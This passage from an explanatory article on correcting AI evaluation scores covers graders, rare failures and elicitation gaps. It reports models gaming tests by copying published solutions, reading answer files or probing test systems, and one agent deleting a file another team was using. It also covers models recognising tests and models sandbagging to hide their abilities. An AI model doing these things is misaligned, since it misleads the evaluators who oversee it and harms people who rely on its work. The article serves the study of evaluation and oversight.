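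This can happen even if the developer never trains on the evaluator's grader. Model judges share many mistakes, so training against one can favour failures that another also misses. Conversely, a developer who finds these failures and penalises them in training will raise the detection rate, and an old correction will then make the new model look worse than it is.

The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) describes gaming as a difficult problem for developers who rely on reinforcement learning. It also mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. According to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute thinks cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, and not only on how capable it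 is.

### How often models game their tests

Reward hacking is when a model passes the check on a task without doing what the task was meant to require. A simple grader records these runs as successes. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. Cheating included searching the internet for published solutions and reading the answer from the test's own files.

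If every pass obtained by cheating counts as a failure, and the test never rejected a genuine solution, the test detected 58.5 of the 73.9 actual failures per 100 attempts, or 79%. Some models' scores were up to five times too high. A model that passed half the tasks but genuinely solved only a tenth would have 90 failures per 100 attempts, of which the test would detect 50, or 56%. The average correction would be much too small for that model.

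*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK institute found cheating in all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks. Claude Mythos Preview attempted to cheat in the smallest share of runs (7.8%) and GPT-5.4 in the largest (14.1%). Among OpenAI's models, the rate fell from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 (11.4%), then rose with GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%).

The range is far wider in *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. A check on free space alone would have passed one run in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

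| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates suggest how much detection rates could vary, though they are not detection rates themselves. Suppose each model also fails 20% of its runs without cheating, and a grader catches all of those failures but none of the cheating. The grader's detection rate would be 96% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 71% for Gemini 4 Neon and 28% for Grok 4.7. Choosing a calibration model from the same developer would not help much, since the two Gemini 4 models differ by more than a factor of two.

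How often a single model cheats can also change with the setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem, 70% of the agents with that experience cheated, compared with 32% of those without it. Labels from agents working alone could therefore give the wrong correction for the same model working in a team.

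Instructions can also change how a model cheats. Kouremetis found that the strictest warning against cheating reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5%, and that the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system. Although there was less cheating overall, a grader that recognised copied solutions but not tampering would catch a smaller share of it.

### Fresh labels for every model

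The obvious solution is to label a new random sample of each model's outputs and use PPI++. The evaluator then doesn't have to assume that the grader treats all models alike, and Fiedler's results support this approach. Evaluators should use it whenever the comparison matters and people can recognise the failures.

Telling two models apart takes many labels when their rates are close. To distinguish A's 6.7% from B's 8.9%, with a 95% interval for the difference that just excludes zero, an evaluator would need about 1,100 labels per model without the grader, or about 800 with PPI++. At ten minutes per label, 800 labels would take more than 130 hours for each model, and a new version or a new set of instructions may require another sample. Testing both models on the same tasks can reduce the number of labels needed, because some of the variation between tasks cancels.

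Checking whether an old correction still applies also takes many labels. The evaluator needs true failures to measure the detection rate, and because only 8.9% of B's outputs are failures, finding 25 of them means labeling about 280 random outputs. Even with 25 failures from each model, the drop in detection rate from 80% to 50% would be only a little larger than chance could explain. Those 280 labels already give a direct estimate of B's failure rate, to within about 3.3 points. Reusing the correction without checking it saves the most work, but it also carries the most risk.

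Fresh labels also give a biased comparison if people miss a larger share of one model's failures than of another's. Suppose labellers catch 90% of A's failures but only 60% of B's, and never reject good work. They will measure failure rates of 6.0% for A and 5.3% for B, so B, the worse model, looks better again. More labels would only narrow the intervals around these wrong figures. Training can cause this difference if it rewards outputs that people approve of, because a convincing mistake then gets the same reward as a right answer.

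Searches for cheating can also miss cases. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, built a tool that looks for cheating in records of past tests. People confirmed each case of successful cheating that the tool reported, but NIST, the centre's parent agency, warns that it may have missed others. Confirming reported cases removes false alarms but does not find missed cases. The UK institute found that neither asking models whether they had cheated nor reading their written reasoning revealed every case.

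*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds loopholes into tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one, without relying on people or model judges to recognise cheating. An evaluator could use these known cases to measure a grader's detection rate separately for each model, with no human labels. The result would apply only to the planted loopholes, though, and a grader may be better or worse at catching those than the ones a model finds for itself.

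## Estimating failures that the test never triggers

Dividing by a catch efficiency or a detection rate leaves a zero unchanged, so a test that recorded no failures needs a different method.

Gauges can also read zero while snow is falling. *The Development and Testing of WMO-SPICE Tipping Bucket Precipitation Gauge Adjustments* (Kochendorfer, Earl and Hodyss, 2019) explains that a heated tipping bucket registers nothing until enough snow has melted to tip it, and wind or evaporation may remove some of the snow first. Meteorologists can add a trace amount when an observer or a separate sensor has detected the snowfall, but an AI evaluator whose test finds no failures usually has no such evidence. The model may fail rarely or never, so the evaluator can give an upper limit on the failure rate but not a correction.

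### What a clean test rules out

If a model fails in a share *F* of uses, the chance that *n* independent runs contain no failures is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *F* ≈ 3/*n*.

When 1,000 runs produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, 1,000 runs would produce no failures less than one time in twenty.

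A grader that catches only 70% of failures raises the limit to 0.3% / 0.7 = 0.43%, or about 4,300 failures in a million uses. The evaluator has to estimate the 70% from failures found elsewhere, since a clean test has none to check. If the grader catches only half of this model's failures, the limit is 0.6%. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million uses would take about 3 million clean runs with a perfect grader.

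Some calculations need a single estimate instead of a limit. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) adds half a failure to the count and one run to the total, so zero failures in 1,000 runs becomes 0.5 / 1,001, or 0.05%. The half failure only keeps the ratio between two rates finite when one count is zero. It resembles a trace correction, but it doesn't reflect any evidence that something went wrong.

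### When real use differs from the test

The 0.3% limit is reliable only if real use resembles the test. Suppose a model fails in 5% of very long conversations and never in short ones, and that 10 of the 1,000 test runs are very long. Even with a perfect grader, there is a 60% chance that the test produces no failures. If a fifth of real conversations are very long, the model fails in 1% of uses, more than three times the limit.

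An evaluator who knows how common long conversations are can give them more weight, but ten long conversations without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%. If the test contains no long conversations, reweighting is impossible. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake by volunteers who were shortening a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The volunteers treated a part of the proof as unused if no other file referred to it. Of the 454,574 parts that met this rule, 96.5% were used within their own file. Adjusting the counts from other files could not have revealed these uses, because the rule left out all uses within the same file.

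OpenAI builds the test from real use. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed the last reply and had the new model write another. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these new replies to predict the rate after release. Across three releases and 20 types of misbehaviour, the predictions were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

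The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. For GPT-5.4 as a whole, the method did not clearly beat the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better for the types of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially.

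### Extrapolating from near misses

Even a test with no failures contains information about risk, because some prompts come closer to causing a failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this with the elicitation probability *p*, the chance that a given prompt produces the failure. They either sample many answers to the same prompt or calculate how likely the model is to write a particular harmful answer. An evaluator can therefore measure a one-in-a-million risk without waiting for the failure to happen.

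As the number of prompts grows, the most dangerous one among them tends to become more dangerous. To forecast how quickly, Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for high scores

ln(share of prompts scoring above *ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*.

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one prompt in *n* exceeds is then

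*ψ*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*,

and converting back gives *p* = exp(−exp(−*ψ*)).

Suppose, for example, that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has one above one in 10,000. The scores for these two probabilities are −2.63 and −2.22, and the line through the two points has *a* = −5.68 and *b* = −19.5. For 100,000 prompts, ln *n* is 11.5, so the score is −1.41 and the elicitation probability is 1.7%.

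| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

An ordinary test with one answer per prompt would almost certainly have found no failures here. But a user who found the worst of 100,000 prompts and tried it 60 times would probably get a failure.

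Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and checked them for useful instructions, the average error was only a factor of 1.5.

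These results come from favourable conditions, because the test prompts and the simulated real prompts came from the same generator. Real attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail, and the fitted line then describes prompts they no longer use. The evaluator also has to define the failure before measuring how close a prompt comes to causing it, so the method cannot forecast a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

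### Estimating new kinds of failure from rare ones

Ecologists estimate how many species they have missed from the number they have seen only once. If many species appear once in a sample, further sampling will probably find new ones. The Good–Turing formula puts the chance that the next observation belongs to a new species at

*s* / *n*,

where *s* is the number of species seen exactly once and *n* is the number of observations. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply it to software faults reported by test users.

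Suppose an AI system fails 200 times in 10,000 runs. The failures fall into 30 kinds, 12 of which occurred only once. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is then about 12 / 200 = 6%. Since 2% of runs fail, about 0.12% of future runs should produce a new kind of failure.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas simulated a program with 20 equally common faults. After 50 reports, the formula's estimate of the chance of meeting an unseen fault averaged 8.1%, while the true chance averaged 7.7%. The estimate was at or above the true chance in only 57% of the samples, far fewer than a 95% limit requires. The formula, which they call a conservative upper bound, is therefore conservative only on average. It also gives zero when no kind of failure occurred exactly once, which includes every test with no failures.

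The formula requires a record of every encounter. Developers often merge duplicate reports, leaving one entry per fault. Every fault then seems to have occurred once, so the formula gives 100%.

A related formula predicts how many new kinds a larger test would find. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, use it to estimate how many theorems and diseases a language model could name. If a further test is *t* times as large as the original, the expected number of new kinds is

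*h*₁*n*₁ + *h*₂*n*₂ + … + *h*ₖ*n*ₖ.

Here *n*₁ is the number of kinds of failure seen once, *n*₂ the number seen twice, and so on, and *k* is the number of terms to include. The weight *h*ₛ is −(−*t*)ˢ times the chance of at least *s* successes in *k* trials, each with a success probability of 1/(*t* + 1). For *t* = 1 and *k* = 3, the weights are 0.875, −0.5 and 0.125. If 12 kinds of failure occurred once, 6 twice and 4 three times, a second test of the same size should find 10.5 − 3 + 0.5 = 8 new kinds.

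In Li and colleagues' results, GPT-4o named fewer theorems than GPT-3.5 (702 versus 868) but had a higher estimated total (1,189 versus 1,064). These estimates can't be tested directly because nobody knows the true totals, but some of the method's estimates are inconsistent with each other. For the small model Mistral 7B, the method estimated 1,723 diseases of particular body parts but only 1,276 human diseases of all kinds, although the second group includes the first. For two other models, the estimated total for theorems was higher than the one for all mathematical concepts, which include theorems. The researchers were extrapolating to 100 times as many answers as they had collected, which probably explains some of the instability.

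### Using the overlap between two searches

Capture–recapture is another method from ecology. Suppose two teams independently look for ways to make a model fail. Team A finds 30 kinds of failure, team B finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. Team B therefore found 12 of team A's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all kinds, there are 24 / 0.4 = 60 kinds in total. This is the gauge formula with team A's list as the reference, except that the list does not have to be complete.

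Chapman's version reduces the bias in small samples:

total = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the overlap. It gives 31 × 25 / 13 − 1 = 58.6. The teams found 42 kinds between them, so about 17 remain undiscovered. If neither team finds anything, this formula also gives zero.

The teams have to search independently. If both start from the same published attacks, they will find many of the same failures. If they find 20 kinds in common, the estimated total drops to about 36, of which the teams have found 34. The search then looks almost complete even if the true total is 60.

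Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested how much independence matters by replaying AI agents' recorded sessions while real interruptions caused two logging systems to lose some entries. A separate ledger kept the true count, usually 316 to 353 actions per run. Comparing the logs with the final state of the agents' environment gave a 95% interval that contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs had technical problems, and counting them all as misses lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%. An interval based only on the two logs, which failed during the same interruptions, contained the true count in just 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by an average of 54 actions.

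The method failed without warning. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The intervals then contained the true count only 19% of the time, but they were hardly any wider. Two teams that use different methods are therefore more useful than two that use the same one, but we can't tell from the overlap alone whether their methods were different enough.

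Evaluators also have to decide which entries on the two lists are the same failure. Theodoro's logs had exact identification numbers for this, but descriptions of AI failures don't. When the simulated studies matched actions by their effects instead of by number, the share of correct intervals fell from 95% to 89% in one environment and to 40% in another. Takamatsu and colleagues point out that false alarms inflate the estimated total because they lengthen one list without adding to the overlap. If 6 of team A's 30 failures were false alarms that team B did not report, removing them would lower the estimate from 58.6 to 47.1.

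### How often models recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in real use. More runs of the same test would then tighten the limit on the model's failure rate under test, not its failure rate in real use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test, saying so and acting on it, and measurements of the three differ greatly.

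When researchers ask directly, models recognise most tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own earlier work without telling it their source. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning often mentioned the format, such as an exam-style question. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a more varied collection of records. A model's chance of rating a random test record as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

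Models mention being tested much less often. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found signs, mostly weak, that models suspected a test in at most 6.1% of six open models' answers to an honesty test. The rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of the 15 models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026). The rate can be higher in tests designed to provoke misconduct. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being evaluated in 1.2% and 26.8% of runs in two groups of such tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. These figures are lower bounds on recognition, since a model can recognise a test without saying so.

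The effect on behaviour is less clear. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed signs of test recognition inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Both findings can be true, because recognition may affect behaviour even when the model does not mention it. Neither study gives a general figure for how much a test understates failures. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that has already declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model said too often that it was being tested.

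### Could recognition play the role of wind speed?

If recognition changes a model's failure rate, an evaluator could in principle correct for it. With a share *r* of real uses that the model takes for tests,

failure rate in use = *r* × rate when it suspects a test + (1 − *r*) × rate when it does not.

Suppose the model fails 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 99% of test runs, it will fail in about 1.04% of them. In real use, where it suspects a test only 5% of the time, it will fail in 4.8% of cases. The formula would correct the difference, but the evaluator first has to measure the 5% failure rate. Only the 10 in 1,000 test runs that the model doesn't recognise provide evidence about it, and there is a 60% chance that none of them fails. Meteorologists would have the same difficulty if every comparison with a reference gauge took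 place in a gale and they needed a correction for light wind.

Tests built from real conversations could fill this gap. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, all three measures of recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. But an evaluator with a large enough sample of such conversations can estimate the failure rate directly from that sample, without the correction.

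Recognition is also much harder to measure than wind. A wind of 5 m/s is the same at every station, but Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that questions chosen to reveal recognition in one model can do little better than chance on another. Models also rated real conversations as more or less test-like depending on which model had written the replies. Heidari and colleagues looked inside the model and found signals that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations, but these signals barely predicted which answers would mention a test (correlations below 0.19).

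The conversations a model recognises as tests also differ from the others in difficulty, subject and other ways, any of which could explain a difference in failure rates. Researchers can isolate the effect of recognition by changing the model's internal signals while keeping the prompt fixed, much as an airflow simulation changes the wind and keeps the snowflakes the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment of this kind on a model that researchers had trained to behave differently during tests. With its internal signals changed, the model behaved in a test as it did with real users. The method requires access to the model's internals, and strong changes can damage the model. Some that Heidari and colleagues tried made one model return empty answers.

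A model could also hide that it recognises a test, whereas wind does not respond to being measured. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) proves under idealised assumptions that if a model can draw finer distinctions than its evaluator, it can answer as though it could not. A model that identified tests by cues the evaluator had overlooked could therefore answer as if it had noticed nothing. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes honest answers and that nobody has tested this assumption.

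For now, recognition is more useful for judging a test than for correcting its score. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend publishing recognition scores with safety results, so readers can see how much a clean result depends on the model behaving the same way whether or not it suspects a test. If a model recognises 990 of 1,000 clean runs as tests and that recognition affects its behaviour, the limit of 0.3% no longer applies to real use. The other ten runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% when the model does not suspect a test.

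## Correcting scores that understate what a model can do

A capability score is a lower bound on what a model can do, apart from lucky guesses and grading mistakes, because a better set-up might turn some failures into passes. Evaluators can't observe the model's full ability, but they can compare its scores under an ordinary set-up and a stronger one. The difference is the elicitation gap.

### How a test loses successes

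Some failures come from the test equipment. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared set-ups on a benchmark of tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts online or in attached files. Many of the Claude models' attempts ended because Anthropic's service returned an error code that the test software could not read. Counting those attempts as failures reduced the measured benefit of a better set-up for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks from 28 percentage points to 14. METR (2026) found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks.

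Refusals lower scores too. A model may have the skill for a task but decline it because of its developer's policy. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a person can remove such obstacles by hand in a small test, but not in a benchmark with hundreds of tasks.

Most benchmarks also stop a model after a set number of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. According to *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated cyberattacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

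### How much a better set-up adds

METR found little benefit from changing the scaffold, the program that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools. It compared its own general scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. Neither product significantly changed the length of task that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 could complete. Raising Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result either.

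AISI found much larger effects on cybersecurity tasks. It measured the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, according to AISI.

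McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five other benchmarks. They started with the highest token budget typical of published work and raised it. They also let models submit more than one answer. In half the runs, the software gave the model its answer's score.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting |
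|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 | +6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 | +17.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 | +10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 | +14.4 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 | +14.2 |

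The gains are in points and overlap, so adding the two columns would count some successes twice. Software gained little from a larger token budget partly because of where the measurements started. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Most of the gap had closed before McFadyen and colleagues started measuring it. The size of an elicitation gap therefore depends on what the evaluator counts as ordinary elicitation.

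The scaffold can matter more than METR's comparison suggests. On the harder GAIA tasks, Starace found that Opus 4.7 scored 56% in a simple loop and 84% with a scaffold that split planning, acting and reviewing into separate roles. The simple loop also had a different web tool and no text editor, so the scaffold's structure may not explain the whole difference. Starace cites a similar gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 33% with one scaffold and 62.2% with another.

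### Studies that omit the set-up

Correcting a score for a weak set-up requires knowing the set-up, which published studies seldom describe fully. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, education and other fields. They obtained the full text of 4,766 and had a language model extract the test settings.

Most papers (71.9%) described how the model was prompted. But only 21.2% of those testing a model with a reasoning mode stated whether the mode was on, and only 5.6% of those testing a model that could use tools stated whether it had access to any tools. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) reported every setting that applied, and that share rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3.0% for those from 2026.

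A set-up that isn't described wasn't necessarily weak, but readers may make wrong assumptions about it, as meteorologists did when they assumed a standard installation for the gauge at Nome, which stood on a roof. Gringras and Salahshoor also show how small losses could compound. If nine settings each preserve 90% of a model's performance, and their effects are independent, only 39% remains. In practice the settings interact, and a good one can make up for a bad one.

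### A correction fitted to strong runs

An evaluator who knows the ordinary set-up could copy the gauge procedure:

1. Choose a random sample of tasks and run an existing model on them with both the ordinary and the strong set-up.
2. Treat the strong score as the reference, and record the conditions that differ, such as the token budget.
3. Fit a formula that predicts the gap from those conditions.
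4. Run a new model with the ordinary set-up and apply the formula to its score.

Suppose the existing model scores 30% with the ordinary set-up and 45% with the strong one. The ratio is 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67, which corresponds to a gauge's catch efficiency. If a new model scores 70% with the ordinary set-up, dividing by the ratio gives 105%, which is impossible because a benchmark score, unlike rainfall, has a fixed maximum.

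A correction in log-odds avoids impossible scores. For a pass rate *p*,

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The log-odds are −0.85 at 30% and −0.20 at 45%, so the strong set-up adds 0.65. The new model's 70% has log-odds of 0.85. Adding 0.65 gives 1.49, which converts back to 1 / (1 + exp(−1.49)) = 82%. The correction adds 15 points to a score of 30% and 12 points to a score of 70%, and it never raises a score to 100%.

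The corrected score is less precise than it looks. If the sample contained 100 tasks and the errors in the two scores were independent, the 95% interval for the shift would run from about 0.07 to 1.23, so the corrected score could be anywhere from 71% to 89%. Running both set-ups on the same tasks usually narrows this range.

Token budget resembles wind speed in one useful way, which is that an evaluator can record it without knowing what the model failed to show. To include it, the evaluator can assume that

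shift = *b* × log₁₀(strong budget / ordinary budget).

If the ordinary budget was 1 million tokens and the strong one 10 million, *b* is 0.65. If the new model scored 70% with a budget of 2 million, the strong budget is five times as large, the shift is 0.45 and the corrected score is 79%. The formula assumes that every tenfold increase in tokens adds the same amount, and this assumption fails once the score levels off. AISI is developing methods to forecast high-budget performance from cheaper runs, but still lists whether they are feasible as an open question.

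No formula helps much when a score is already near 100%. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 passed nearly all of the longest tasks in its cyber suite with only 2.5 million tokens. For a score of 98%, the ratio in the example would give 147%, and the log-odds shift would give 99%. We can't tell from either figure how the model would do on longer tasks.

### When the gap changes between models

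Both corrections assume that the gap measured on one model applies to the next. Starace's results can be used to test this. Opus 4.7's scores of 56% and 84% give a ratio of 0.67, which happens to match the invented example, and a log-odds shift of 1.42. The table shows the ratio and the shift applied to two other models' scores in the simple loop.

| Model | Simple loop | Best scaffold | Ratio correction | Log-odds correction |
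|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 86% | 104% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 76% | 82% | about 114% | 93% |

The ratio gives impossible scores for both models. The log-odds correction improves Gemini's score, from 17 points too low to 4 points too high, but worsens GPT-5.5's, from 6 points too low to 11 points too high. These figures are subject to sampling error because there were only 86 questions, but Starace's statistical test across all five models and both difficulty levels also rejected a constant shift in log-odds.

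The correction can even have the wrong sign. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) reports that adding constraints to a simple prompt for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score from 93% to 97% on 100 problems, but lowered GPT-5's from 96.4% to 94.0% on the full set of 1,317. An evaluator who had fitted the correction to GPT-4o would have raised GPT-5's score for the simple prompt, even though GPT-5 did worse with the supposedly stronger one.

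The gap between a model's score and what it can do isn't consistently larger or smaller for newer models. AISI found that newer models gain more from a large token budget, so a correction fitted to an older model would be too small for a newer one. At 50 million tokens per task, the trend in cyber time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper than at 2.5 million. But McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gain less when evaluators divide a fixed budget among ten separate attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

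The safer method is to run the strong set-up on a random sample of tasks for every new model. The PPI++ formula for human labels works here too, with strong runs in place of the labels. Suppose the new model passes 70% of 1,000 tasks with the ordinary set-up, and 72% of a random 100. The strong set-up passes 83% of those 100. With *λ* at 0.5, the estimate for the whole benchmark is 83 + 0.5 × (70 − 72) = 82%. If each strong run uses ten times as many tokens as an ordinary one, the sample uses as many tokens as the full ordinary test. The estimate is uncertain by about 7 points in either direction, but the evaluator no longer has to assume that the gap between set-ups is the same for two models.

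### What the strong set-up misses and adds

Even strong test set-ups miss some ability, just as double-fence gauges miss some snow. McFadyen and colleagues call their results a conservative lower bound because they used one simple scaffold and no elaborate search methods. All six models tested on TerminalBench were still improving when they reached the limit of 10 million tokens, and all ten tested on AISI's cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million.

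Evaluators often raise the token budget until the score levels off and report that score. METR (2026) notes that this measure is not well defined if the score never levels off. Even if it does, that shows only that more tokens no longer help with that scaffold, and the score might start rising again with a different one.

A perfect correction would therefore recover only the strong set-up's score, which is itself a lower bound on the model's ability. An actual correction can overshoot that score, as it did for GPT-5.5. A corrected score of 82% is only a prediction that the model can pass that many tasks, which a strong run with the same score would demonstrate.

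Some strong set-ups also add ability that the model lacks. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a capable model studies a type of task and builds a scaffold that lets a weaker model perform much better. The weaker model then follows a method it might not have found alone. The higher score fairly measures the combined system, but crediting all of it to the weaker model would be like counting snow blown into a gauge from the ground as snowfall.

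Telling a model whether its answers are correct can have a similar effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that resubmitting added 25.2 points when the software gave models this feedback, and 9.3 when it didn't. If each guess independently has a 20% chance of being right, a model that keeps guessing until the software accepts an answer will succeed within ten guesses 89% of the time. Such feedback is realistic for code that a user can run and check, but not for a medical question whose answer nobody knows yet.

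Even the 9.3 points without feedback overstate what a user would get, because the researchers counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was right, and a user would still have to pick out the right one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The strong set-up therefore has to match the question. Allowing retries without penalty may suit an estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve, but it is misleading for a model that has to answer once.

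### Models that underperform on purpose

All of these methods assume that the model is trying to succeed. A model that deliberately scores below its ability is sandbagging, and it might do so only when it recognises a test. Suppose a model can do 80% of the tasks but limits itself to 30% with the ordinary set-up and 45% with the strong one. The evaluator would calculate the same ratio and log-odds shift as for an honest model with those scores. Mahran cites an experiment in which researchers trained models to imitate the ability profile of a weaker model. This shows that models can conceal their ability in this way, but not that they do so unprompted.

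Mahran's theory describes an AI system by which inputs it can tell apart. For example, a model that cannot distinguish safe code from subtly unsafe code has to treat both alike, and an evaluator that can distinguish them will notice this if it tests both. Tests can therefore expose a missing distinction, but they cannot rule out a hidden one, because a model that can tell the two apart can answer as if it couldn't.

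No test of behaviour can therefore distinguish an exact imitation of a weaker model from the weaker model itself. More prompting or better tools won't help if the concealment survives them. A more discerning evaluator can catch an imperfect imitation, but finding none doesn't show that the evaluator was discerning enough. Mahran concludes that anyone making a safety argument from behaviour alone has to assume the model's cooperation to claim that it lacks an ability.

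The theory assumes that each reply depends only on the current input. It concerns a model's ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for a task but may not be sufficient, and it doesn't estimate how often models sandbag. Its results don't rule out methods that disrupt the concealment instead of asking the model to try harder. Mahran cites experiments in which further training recovered locked abilities, and others in which small random changes to a model's weights exposed sandbagging.

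Evaluators can also use evidence other than scores. For its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR read the model's reasoning and relied on OpenAI's statements about the model's training and expected abilities. A model may be able to shape its written reasoning as well as its answers. Mahran shows that if the evaluator compares the sources of evidence, a model that controls one of them can hide only what the others miss. The developer's records are therefore most useful if the model did not influence them.

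### Benchmarks that overstate ability

The errors described so far mostly make models look less able than they are, but benchmarks can also overstate their ability. Kapoor and colleagues argue that any task precise enough for automatic grading is also precise enough for developers to train on. Training tasks increasingly resemble benchmark tasks, and some software platforms are now used for both testing and training. A model can then do well even on unseen questions because they are similar to the ones it trained on.

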